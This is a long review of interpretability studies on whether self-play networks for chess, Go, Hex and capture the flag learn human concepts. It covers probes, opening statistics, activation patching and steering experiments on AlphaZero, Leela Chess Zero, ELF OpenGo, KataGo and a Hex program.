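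If this is right, material comes first because of how chess works when played badly, and any learner that starts from random play should learn about it early. Human beginners also learn about material early, but usually because someone tells them, so the shared order would have different causes in people and in AlphaZero.

Hammersborg and Strümke took their test positions from self-play games because no database of human games exists for these boards, so the order they found is not a product of probing on human positions. The program on the smaller board learned to play optimally but represented being in check only weakly throughout training, while the program on the larger board learned to represent check. They had expected check to be important on every board because it severely restricts the legal moves, and they attribute the difference to the smaller number of moves available on the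 smaller board.

Their 6-by-6 model also shows why the untrained control is necessary, because material advantage and mate threats were detectable in the network before training.

### Kramnik's assessment

Kramnik used games between versions of AlphaZero to judge the order in which it learned. McGrath and colleagues saved four versions from a single training run, at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and had each play 100 games against the next. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 against its predecessor, and the version at 64,000 steps won 79, drew 20 and lost one. For the last pairing, the article gives 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the later version, which add up to only 80 games.

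Kramnik found that after 16,000 training steps AlphaZero had a crude understanding of material. It misjudged complicated positions and lost pieces in bad exchanges. After 32,000 steps it had a solid grasp of material and beat the earlier version by exploiting these mistakes.

Vladimir Kramnik thought king safety was the main difference between AlphaZero at 32,000 and 64,000 training steps. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own, while the 64,000-step version gave up material for long-term attacks that succeeded. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted material that the 64,000-step version had sacrificed, defended well, and won with the extra pieces. Kramnik saw less difference between the 64,000-step and 128,000-step versions in quiet positions and endgames.

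Kramnik's assessment matches the value regression, in which AlphaZero learns material mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and king safety gains most of its weight after 32,000. He wrote it before seeing the other results, so the agreement is some evidence that it is accurate. But it is one expert's judgement of one training run, and he would naturally describe what he saw in terms of material and king safety, as strong players do.

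Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play, as people tend to. According to Doggers, the researchers tested this by generating games from a set of sharp openings, such as the Najdorf, and a set of quieter ones, such as the Queen's Gambit Declined. They found circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's view but said that establishing the order would take further work.

### Openings and the history of chess

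If chess ideas had a single natural order of discovery, AlphaZero might learn them in the order humans did. McGrath and colleagues tested this on openings, because the ChessBase archive records how human opening play has changed since the fifteenth century.

White has 20 possible first moves. In the earliest recorded games, players almost always advanced the king's pawn two squares (1. e4). Over the centuries, they added alternatives, such as advancing the queen's pawn (1. d4) or a bishop's pawn (1. c4) two squares, or moving a knight (1. Nf3). AlphaZero's network started with nearly equal probabilities for all 20 moves, then shifted toward fewer of them during training.

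McGrath and colleagues measure this variety by its entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each first move. If someone always plays the same move, H is 0. If all 20 moves are equally likely, it is log₂ 20, or about 4.32. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally likely moves that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

| | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
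|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero's network, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero's network, after 1 million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |

Human play became more varied while AlphaZero's became less so, but AlphaZero's play still ended up more varied than human play. This is the main reason McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero does not repeat the history of human chess.

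AlphaZero's opening probabilities hardly changed for the first 25,000 steps. Then 1. e4 and 1. d4 gained ground rapidly, and the network fully adopted 1. e4 as a sensible move within 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. Black's four most popular replies to 1. e4 initially had a combined probability of 20%, as expected if all 20 legal moves were equally likely. By 60,000 steps they had 80%. Some other moves gained probability only briefly during this period. After 1. e4 e5, for example, the network favoured 2. d4 before settling on the standard knight move, 2. Nf3.

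This burst of opening knowledge overlaps with the rise in decodable concepts around 32,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise good openings only once it has the right concepts, particularly material and mobility. They describe a natural sequence in which the network first learns piece values, then rapidly discovers basic openings, and finally goes through a long period of refinement. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish that the concepts led to the openings, since a general improvement in the network around that time could have produced both.

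The comparison with history also has a weakness that the researchers acknowledge. The human record consists mainly of games by fairly expert players and reflects the collective knowledge of many people, while AlphaZero's record follows a single player from its first games as a complete beginner. If the human record included beginners' first games, human openings would probably look much more random at the start too. The result therefore rules out the idea that AlphaZero's training retraces recorded opening theory, but it is weaker evidence on whether AlphaZero learns in a different order from an individual person.

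ChessBase calls AlphaZero's shift from counting material to subtler concepts "surprisingly human-like". This compares AlphaZero to one person learning chess, whereas the opening results compare it to human players collectively. AlphaZero can resemble an individual learner without its openings developing as they did among human players.

### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can train AlphaZero again from new random parameters, whereas they can't rerun human history. Nenad Tomašev, a co-author, told Doggers that this makes AlphaZero a "Petri dish" for studying whether chess theory would develop the same way twice. He said the runs agree to some extent, but by no means completely.

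Separate training runs of AlphaZero give similar results for human concepts. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second run and found the same broad patterns in the what–when–where plots. They also fitted the value regression to three runs, and material and the subtler concepts gained weight in the same order in each.

The runs disagree on openings. A famous example is the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's classical reply is 3… a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn. The alternative 3… Nf6, called the Berlin defence, long had a reputation as slightly worse, until Kramnik used it successfully in his world championship match against Garry Kasparov in 2000. Many experts now consider the two equally good. Four separately trained networks gave the replies these probabilities:

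| Training run | 3… Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3… a6 (classical reply) | 3… Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two networks strongly favour the Berlin defence and two strongly favour the classical reply. McGrath and colleagues conclude that even the same program can master chess in more than one way. They add that the split supports the human opinion that neither move is clearly better.

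Each network's strong preference for one opening move is odd if the moves are nearly equal, but the training loop may help explain it. The network's move probabilities guide the search, and the network is trained to match the search's move choices. If two moves lead to equally good positions, their average values don't correct a small, accidental early lead for one of them, and that lead can grow until the move has a probability of 90%. Networks could then favor different moves while representing and evaluating the positions in much the same way, so different opening preferences are not good evidence of different concepts.

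Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, object that the AlphaZero study is impossible to reproduce because DeepMind never released the network. They instead probed 12 checkpoints from a family of Leela Chess Zero networks with the same architecture as AlphaZero. They tested for eight concepts, plus random labels as a control, and found a "striking similarity" to the original plots for every one. The networks first learned to represent check strongly, and soon afterwards threats to either side's queen. They represented concepts about pawns more strongly in the earlier layers.

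A different group trained the networks in this replication, using games generated by volunteers' computers, so the findings are unlikely to be an accident of DeepMind's code or of a lucky run. But Hammersborg and Strümke compared the plots by eye and could not match their checkpoints to AlphaZero's training steps. Their eight concepts are also a small fraction of the original list. And because Leela Chess Zero copies AlphaZero's design, the agreement between them shows that one kind of learner reaches the same concepts repeatedly, but not whether a very different kind would.

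### Factors found without labels

All the results so far depend on concepts that people had already written as code. *[Linkpost] Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, praises the study but raises the concern that researchers will struggle to extend the approach to fuzzier domains, where nobody can reliably write such code. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to work without hand-coded concepts.

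Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, looks for recurring patterns in the activations. The researchers stack a block's activations, none of which is negative, into a large table Z, with one row for each square of each position and 256 columns. They approximate it by a product of two smaller tables:

Z ≈ ΩF.

Each row of F is a factor, a recurring pattern of 256 numbers. Each row of Ω lists how much of each factor is present on one square of one position. The method chooses both tables to make the approximation as close as possible without negative numbers in either. One factor therefore can't cancel out part of another, which tends to make the factors easier to interpret separately. McGrath and colleagues extracted 36 factors from each block, or 720 in total.

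Ω gives the amount of each factor on every square, so the researchers can draw any factor on a chessboard, with darker shading where more of it is present. They look at many positions and try to identify what the shaded squares have in common. According to ChessBase, some factors mark squares that the opponent's pieces threaten, and others mark good candidate moves for the player.

Such factors strengthen the case that AlphaZero contains human concepts, because the method that produced them, unlike the probes, used no human labels. The evidence is less rigorous than the probe scores, however, because people named the factors by looking at pictures, and a person who examines 720 pictures will find some that resemble familiar ideas. A name like "squares under threat" is a guess until someone writes it as a function and tests it on new positions.

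Most of the factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. Tom McGrath told ChessBase that there are "loads of factors we don't understand yet" and that the researchers don't know how the factors relate to one another. This matches the plateaus in the what–when–where plots, which led McGrath and colleagues to conclude that the human concepts they tested mainly describe the earlier part of the network.

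The unexplained factors could represent ideas that no human player has. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to find certain patterns meaningful that make little sense to people, and that humans may be missing something important about chess. More ordinarily, a factor may mix several familiar concepts, because 36 patterns are too few to keep everything in a block separate. It may also represent a step in choosing a move that players never needed to name. The factorisation cannot distinguish between these cases, and McGrath and colleagues say that explaining the later blocks will require new techniques.

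## Human concepts in self-play networks for Go, Hex and other games

Almost all the evidence in chess comes from AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. If self-play leads to human concepts in general, it should do so in other games too. Human concepts are harder to study in Go than in chess because the stones are all alike and many Go terms, such as "influence" and "good shape", aren't defined precisely enough to code. Go researchers therefore had no equivalent of Stockfish's evaluation function to take labels from.

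### Corner sequences in AlphaGo Zero

Go players usually begin in the corners, where they need the fewest stones to surround territory. Over centuries they have worked out joseki, sequences of corner moves that give both sides a fair result. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues show five examples of joseki from professional play that the program discovered during its three days of training, among them the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. They record when each sequence first occurred and plot how often it occurred. The frequency is better evidence, because a sequence might turn up once by accident in 4.9 million games. The paper doesn't give the share of known joseki that the program found.

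AlphaGo Zero's corner play changed as it trained. After 10 hours, it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player takes a corner from the opponent by placing a stone on the third line from both edges. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later favoured a new variation. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, changed in a similar way. According to 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, a hobbyist's analysis, the program found a simple reply to the 3-3 invasion about a third of the way through its training. It later played that reply less often and another, which it had found in the meantime, more often.

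Systems that learn from human games can also make such departures from human joseki. An earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, also played the 3-3 invasion unusually early. DeepMind explains that textbooks had advised against this because the standard sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the standard moves, although this made the corner slightly less secure.

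DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge" within days. The joseki support this as a description of its behaviour but are weaker evidence about what the network represents. Each move in a joseki is a good local move, so two strong players can arrive at the whole sequence one move at a time, and no part of the network needs to represent it as a unit. The search may also find moves that the network alone would miss. As with AlphaZero's chess openings, a change in which joseki AlphaGo Zero prefers does not imply that its concepts changed.

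The same caution applies to the other evidence in the paper. Silver and colleagues infer from AlphaGo Zero's games that it understood life and death (whether a group can avoid capture), influence and territory. After three hours of training it greedily captured stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed the basics of all three concepts. Although the network was trained without human games, its top-ranked move matched the move a professional had played in 49.0% of positions, compared with 54.3% for a network of the same design that they trained on human games.

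### Go terms decoded from players' comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked at the activations instead and took their labels from players' written comments on positions. The games come from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games between 1994 and 2016. Of about 10,000 games, 9,524 used a full-size board, and these contain 458,182 comments with a median length of 14 words.

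The researchers picked the 30 most common Go terms in the comments. For each term, they fitted linear probes to predict from the activations whether a position's comment contains it. As a control, they did the same for 60 ordinary words, such as "the" and "hope". They also wrote rules to detect four patterns on the board itself: walls, cuts, eyes and ladders. A wall, for example, is a row of at least four touching stones of one colour.

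Comments are noisy labels because reviewers often mention things that did not happen in the game and often leave out threats because they are obvious to both players. A probe therefore can't reach a perfect score even if the network encodes the concept perfectly.

Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks. They trained one to imitate human moves from 228,000 games, and it reached the level of a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source self-play program similar to AlphaGo Zero. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To see what this measures, take one random position whose comment mentions a term and another whose comment does not. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives the first position the higher score, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. These are some of the scores, each from the layer where the probe did best:

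| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation-trained network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Atari | threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
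| Eye | empty space that one colour surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | toward the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Probes predicted the Go terms significantly better than the control words. The average score over all 30 terms was 0.68 for the imitation-trained network and 0.70 for the self-play network. For the four patterns that the researchers detected by rule, the averages were 0.96 and 0.98. Tomlin and colleagues point out that noise in the comments explains much of this gap, so the low score for "sente" is not good evidence that the networks lack the concept.

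The highest scores also need careful interpretation. "Pincer", "joseki" and "fuseki" are mainly opening terms, so a probe could do well on them just by detecting that there are few stones on the board. The control words show that a probe can score well through this kind of indirect association. "Opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms, and Tomlin and colleagues suggest that it correlates with certain Go concepts. "Ko" is a more convincing case, since ko fights are not confined to the opening.

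The layers where concepts are easiest to decode provide further evidence that the networks compute something relevant. The four board patterns were easiest to decode in the early layers of both networks. Most of the terms from comments were easiest to decode in the middle to late layers, although the scores fell again at the end of the self-play network. If the probes relied only on simple properties of the board, such as the number of stones, they should have done about as well on the raw input. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the later layers contain abstractions similar to those in the comments. However, they report a comparison with an untrained network only for the imitation-trained network, so the self-play result lacks a control that the chess study had.

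The two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97 across words, but this doesn't show that a network learns the same concepts from human games as from self-play. Both sets of probes used the same positions and comments. On any network, a term with noisy labels will score low and a term that appears only in openings will score high, so the correlation would be strong even if the networks represented the game quite differently.

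The self-play network did slightly better on most terms. Tomlin and colleagues warn against attributing this to self-play, because the networks also differ in their input and in strength. The imitation-trained network receives the number of liberties of each stone, while ELF OpenGo receives only the stones, the recent history and the colour to move. This difference makes ELF OpenGo's higher score for atari more impressive, since a group is in atari when it has one liberty left.

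### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

Hex is a game for two players on a board of hexagonal cells. They take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty cell. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. Stones never move, and neither player can capture any. The game cannot end in a draw, and with perfect play the first player wins.

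In Hex, two stones of the same colour form a bridge if they do not touch but have two empty neighbouring cells in common. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the stones by filling the other. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect who wins, whichever colour fills it, so playing there wastes a move.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested a Hex program for these and seven other concepts from human strategy guides. Another researcher, Andy Jones, had trained the program on a 9-by-9 board with AlphaZero's method. Playing first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

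For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards rather than taking positions from games. They placed the concept's pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy stones. For boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's stones and kept everything else statistically the same. This removes many confounders found in real game positions, but the boards may be unlike any the program was trained on.

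As a control, they moved every cell to a new place, using the same scrambling for all boards. A scrambled board contains the same information, but a bridge on it no longer looks like a bridge. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones. For example, a probe that is right about bridges on 90% of real boards and 60% of scrambled ones has a selectivity of 0.3.

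To test whether the program can act on a concept, Lovering and colleagues built another 100 boards for each concept. In the test for bridges, White intrudes on a bridge that Black needs to win, and Black loses unless it fills the other cell immediately. They made the situations urgent because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position that Black was sure to win, the program took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Ignoring a bridge when already winning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the program lacks the concept.

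By the end of training, probes could detect the concepts, and the program could use all those that help connect stones. But representation and behaviour did not fully match in three respects.

The Hex program began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training, before the probes of its network began to improve. This order is possible because the program combines a network with a search. By looking a move or two ahead, the search can find that filling the other cell of a bridge saves the game. Training then adjusts the network to match the search, and the concept becomes decodable. Lovering and colleagues found that the program passed the tests with its search before the network could pass them alone, which supports this explanation. A self-play system's move that fits a human concept may therefore come from the search rather than the network.

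Probes decoded a pattern best from the final layers when it was already connected to the edges, so that using it would win the game, and from the middle layers when it stood alone in the middle of the board. The network therefore does not seem to encode "bridge" in one place. Lovering and colleagues suggest that urgent patterns need more information from the whole board, or that they matter more directly to the choice of a move. Another possible explanation is that a pattern connected to both edges is almost a winning chain, so a probe on the final layers may be detecting that Black is about to win rather than the bridge itself.

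The program did worst on dead cells. At the end of training it still wasted moves in 25% of the tests for such cells, and probes also had lower scores for these concepts. The program may not have fully learned the concepts, or it may waste moves because they don't change the result of a game that is already decided, so training did not discourage them. People find dead cells useful partly because they simplify analysis, which the training objective does not reward.

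The Hex network also learned the geometry of the board, which is more basic than any of the nine concepts. Unlike AlphaZero's chess network, it receives the board as a plain list of cells with no built-in information about which ones touch, so it had to learn this from the results of games. Lovering and colleagues compared the weights that its first layer attaches to each cell. By the 15th of 20 training checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board.

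These behavioural tests alter the board and not the activations, so they show that the program acts as the concept requires, but not that the encoding found by the probe is responsible. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that all their tests for useful patterns could be described as blocking an opponent who is about to win, which the program might do without distinguishing one pattern from another.

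### Groups of stones in KataGo's evaluation

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, tried to discover which combinations of stones affect KataGo's estimate of White's chances, without using concept labels. They removed stones from a position and recorded how the estimate changed.

They chose ten stones, five of each colour, and left the others in place as background. For every subset T of the ten, they calculated

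v(T) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the network's probability that White wins when only the stones in T remain alongside the background. With ten stones, this means evaluating 1,024 boards. The interaction of a set of stones S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, and |S| is the number of stones in S. It measures the effect of having all the stones in S together, beyond what smaller combinations contribute. Suppose v is 0 with neither of two stones on the board, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 1.5 with both. Their interaction is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, so the stones are worth more together than separately.

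Zhou and colleagues added a second type of interaction, which takes effect if any stone in a set is present, and fitted both types to keep the number of large interactions as small as possible. Over 90% of the interactions had little effect, but the remaining ones, roughly 100 to 250 per position, were still too many for a person to study. They therefore looked for groups of stones that appeared in many interactions. Each group receives a share of every interaction that contains it. For example, a three-stone group gets three fifths of a five-stone interaction.

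Professional Go players helped choose 50 such groups and interpreted some of the results. In several cases their judgment matched the network's scores. Including a particular white stone in one group lowered its score for White, and the players thought that playing this stone had wasted a move. Other results confused them. Two groups shared three of their four stones, yet one scored +1.34 for White and the other −1.71. On this scale, +1.34 would raise White's chance of winning from 50% to about 79%, and −1.71 would lower it to about 15%.

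Zhou and colleagues hope that such surprises will teach people new shapes, but the surprises may come from the method, which takes stones off the board and creates positions that would never arise in a game. KataGo's estimates for these positions may be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues had to correct for one such problem, because the estimates levelled off when one colour had many more stones than the other. The players who judged the shapes were also co-authors, and nobody tested whether the confusing shapes help anyone play better. Even the successful cases show only what KataGo's evaluation depends on, because the method doesn't use the network's activations.

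### Capture the flag

Researchers have also decoded concepts from agents that play video games. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents at DeepMind to play capture the flag in a version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home. Each agent receives only the pixels of its own view and the points it earns. Thirty different agents learned by playing with and against one another, so this was not self-play in the strict sense, but no agent learned from human games.

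Jaderberg and colleagues took 200 yes-or-no features from the game engine, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", and fitted linear probes to predict them from an agent's internal state. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases had an AUC of 0.91 for this agent, compared with 0.70 for a weaker baseline agent that learned by ordinary self-play. The stronger agent's network also had an external memory, which may account for some of the difference, since the network was especially good at encoding features of the past.

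The agents first encoded facts about their own base, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and only later about tagging opponents or what their teammate was doing. After 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate was holding the flag was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active if and only if the teammate was holding it. The agents also learned some human tactics and later dropped them, as AlphaGo Zero did with some joseki. For example, they learned to follow a teammate who had the flag, then mostly stopped.

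This extends the chess result to a game with hidden information and a visual world, but the concepts are simpler than king safety, and many are plain facts about the current state of the game. The screen shows the flags' status, and agents received points for events such as capturing a flag, so the designers had already singled out some of the concepts the probes found. "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" is more impressive because the answer depends on what the agent is going to do.

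### Research on Go and Hex since 2025

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 look for human concepts inside self-play networks for Go or Hex. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) cites three studies in its summary of research on concepts in game-playing networks. They cover chess, Go and Hex, and all date from 2022. Recent research has mostly examined other systems. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies linear probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a single-player box-pushing puzzle. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have language models write short programs that detect features of good positions. They developed this method for chess and extended it to Go, shogi and draughts. They say it does not test whether an engine reasons with these features.

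Chen and colleagues study a language model that learned Go partly from expert knowledge, but their test is relevant because it separates a concept from things that usually accompany it. They made 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. In one position of each pair, a certain move puts a group in atari. In the other, the same move leaves the group with an extra liberty. The model answered correctly for both positions in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1%, it answered "atari" both times, which suggests that it was responding to groups with few liberties rather than counting the liberties.

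A probe on a self-play network could make the same mistake, and the score of 0.73 for atari in ELF OpenGo does not rule this out. KataGo's estimates distinguish the paired positions. The player's estimated chance of winning after the move averages 48.0% when the move creates atari and 4.6% when it does not. But this is not independent evidence, because Chen and colleagues used KataGo's estimates to select the positions, and those estimates include a search. The positions are public, so researchers could run them through a self-play network without search and check whether the output of a probe for atari changes when the stone moves.

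## Whether the networks use the concepts found in them

Paired Go positions could show that a self-play network encodes atari itself rather than just something that usually accompanies it. But even a perfect result would not show whether the encoding affects the network's moves.

A concept can be decodable from a residual network that doesn't use it, because the network carries information forward even when later layers ignore it. Training removes this unused information only if it makes the predictions worse. Researchers have two main ways of altering an encoding to test whether the network uses it.

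In activation patching, they run the network on two positions and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. In feature steering, they choose a direction in the activations that seems to encode a feature and add or remove some of it:

h′ = h + α · a · d.

Here h is the layer's activations, d is the feature's direction, and a is how strongly the feature is active. The researcher chooses α, where 1 doubles the feature, −1 removes it, and −2 pushes it as far below zero as it was above. Schut and colleagues amplified concept directions in AlphaZero in a similar way. The behavioural tests in Hex altered only the board.

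Damage to almost any part of a network will change its output somehow. For an intervention to be good evidence that the network uses a concept, the output must therefore change in the way expected for that concept.

### One intervention, step by step

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used patching to test whether Leela Chess Zero's network computes with future moves. The study examined the network alone, without its search. The network learned to match searches produced by an earlier Leela network, and it plays at a rating of about 2600 on the chess website Lichess, well above most amateurs.

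This network, unlike AlphaZero's, is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It has 15 layers and a separate list of 768 activations for each square. Researchers can therefore alter the activations for one square, such as h4, and leave those for the other 63 alone.

In one test position, White wins by sacrificing a knight on g6. Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a separate move, so the sacrifice is the first move, the capture is the second and the checkmate is the third.

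1. They run the network on the position and record the probability of the knight sacrifice.
2. They make a small change at h6, after which the network no longer favours the sacrifice. They run the network on this altered position and save its activations.
3. They run the network on the original position again. At one chosen layer, they replace the activations for h4 with the saved ones from the altered position.
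4. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the researchers compare the new probability of the sacrifice with the one from step 1.

The two boards are identical at h4, so any difference in the activations there must come from the network's computations about the rest of the board. If replacing these activations with those from the other board makes a knight move to g6 less likely, then information stored at h4, the square the rook would later move to, contributed to the choice of the knight move.

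In this position, patching had its largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in a middle layer and at g6 in a late layer. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the boards differ only at h6 and the policy head calculates a move's probability from the squares where the piece starts and lands. The effect at h4 is what one would expect if the network looks ahead.

### Results on 22,500 puzzles

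Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which come from human games and have a single winning move. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave one of the winner's moves a probability above 10%. They then kept only those in which Leela gave each of the winner's moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles that are hard to solve at a glance but that Leela solves.

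They also used the small network to choose how to alter each board. They looked for changes that made the winning move bad according to Leela but hardly affected the small network's output, so that patching would target whatever Leela computes beyond simple rules of thumb.

They measured each effect on the log odds of the winning move, the same scale that Zhou and colleagues used for White's chance of winning. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, and these effects averaged 0.55.

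The information then has to get from the third move's square to the first move's square. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between squares. Each head calculates a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information passes from one to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in head 12 of layer 12 linked the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

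Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads in the network. In longer puzzles, they blocked information leaving the third move's square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore applies a human concept, the way a rook or knight moves, to a piece that has not arrived yet. But its designers supplied part of this concept, because the input lists, for every square, which squares some piece could reach from it in one move.

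Finally, they fitted a probe to predict the third move from the activations, given where the first move lands. After layer 12, it predicted the third move's landing square correctly in 92% of held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in 15% on a network with random parameters. The puzzles all had one clearly best line and were ones Leela solves, so the figure for ordinary positions would probably be lower.

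### Sharing a procedure is different from sharing a concept

A concept such as king safety describes a position, while looking ahead is a procedure for choosing a move. A learner can share one with humans without sharing the other. Two players may both look three moves ahead but judge the resulting positions by different ideas, and a program could encode every textbook concept but apply them only to the current board. The look-ahead experiments therefore show that Leela's network chooses moves somewhat as human players do, but they give little evidence about whether it represents positions using the same concepts.

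Unlike AlphaZero's piece values, look-ahead is already part of the training loop, as tree search. The network receives only the search's final move probabilities, so it can't have copied the search step by step, but it will match those probabilities better if it looks ahead on its own. Learned look-ahead is therefore weaker evidence that the game alone leads a learner to a human way of thinking.

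### How far the network looks ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same network and counting moves the same way. The seventh move is the player's own fourth turn.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In pattern 112, for example, the second move lands on the same square as the first, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the third lands elsewhere. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect for most patterns, but its size varied greatly, from strong for 11223 to barely visible for 11233. In about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than on a random network. He concludes that the seventh move is close to the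 limit of how far ahead the network looks.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each position. To see whether the network compares lines, Cruz found 609 puzzles in which it divided most of its probability between two first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. We would expect this if the network's preference between the two moves depends on what can follow each of them.

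The opponent's moves may be an example of a concept that the network encodes but does not use. Probes could find the squares of the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. The network may instead use the opponent's moves in a way that is too spread out for patching one square at a time to reveal. Jenner and colleagues also suggest that if patching hides the opponent's best reply, the player's first move looks no worse than before, so its probability would not be expected to fall. A patching experiment that finds no effect is thus hard to interpret, much like a low probe score.

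It is also unclear, as Cruz acknowledges, whether the network plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way. Head 12 of layer 12 responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which suggests a general method. But this head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and head 17 in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. A general planning procedure would have no obvious need for this division.

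### Correct moves that later layers override

A network may look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines this by passing each layer's activations through the rest of the network with the later layers' contributions removed, which shows the move the network would favour if it stopped at that layer. In some puzzles, which the paper calls forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output does not. With nearly the same filters that Jenner and colleagues used, the paper reports 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves.

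One explanation would be that look-ahead fails in the forgotten puzzles and earlier layers find the right move by luck. When the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests, however, the results were similar to those on solved puzzles:

- Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect.
- In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, setting the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 to zero had a larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.
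- Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

The researchers instead attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% require a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network prefers a quiet move. This preference makes sense in most games but leads to mistakes when a sacrifice is needed.

They tested this explanation by steering. They used ordinary positions to calculate which direction in the activations would, on average, make the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, as Stockfish scores them. They then shifted the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than steering in random directions did. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had solved. With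 the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

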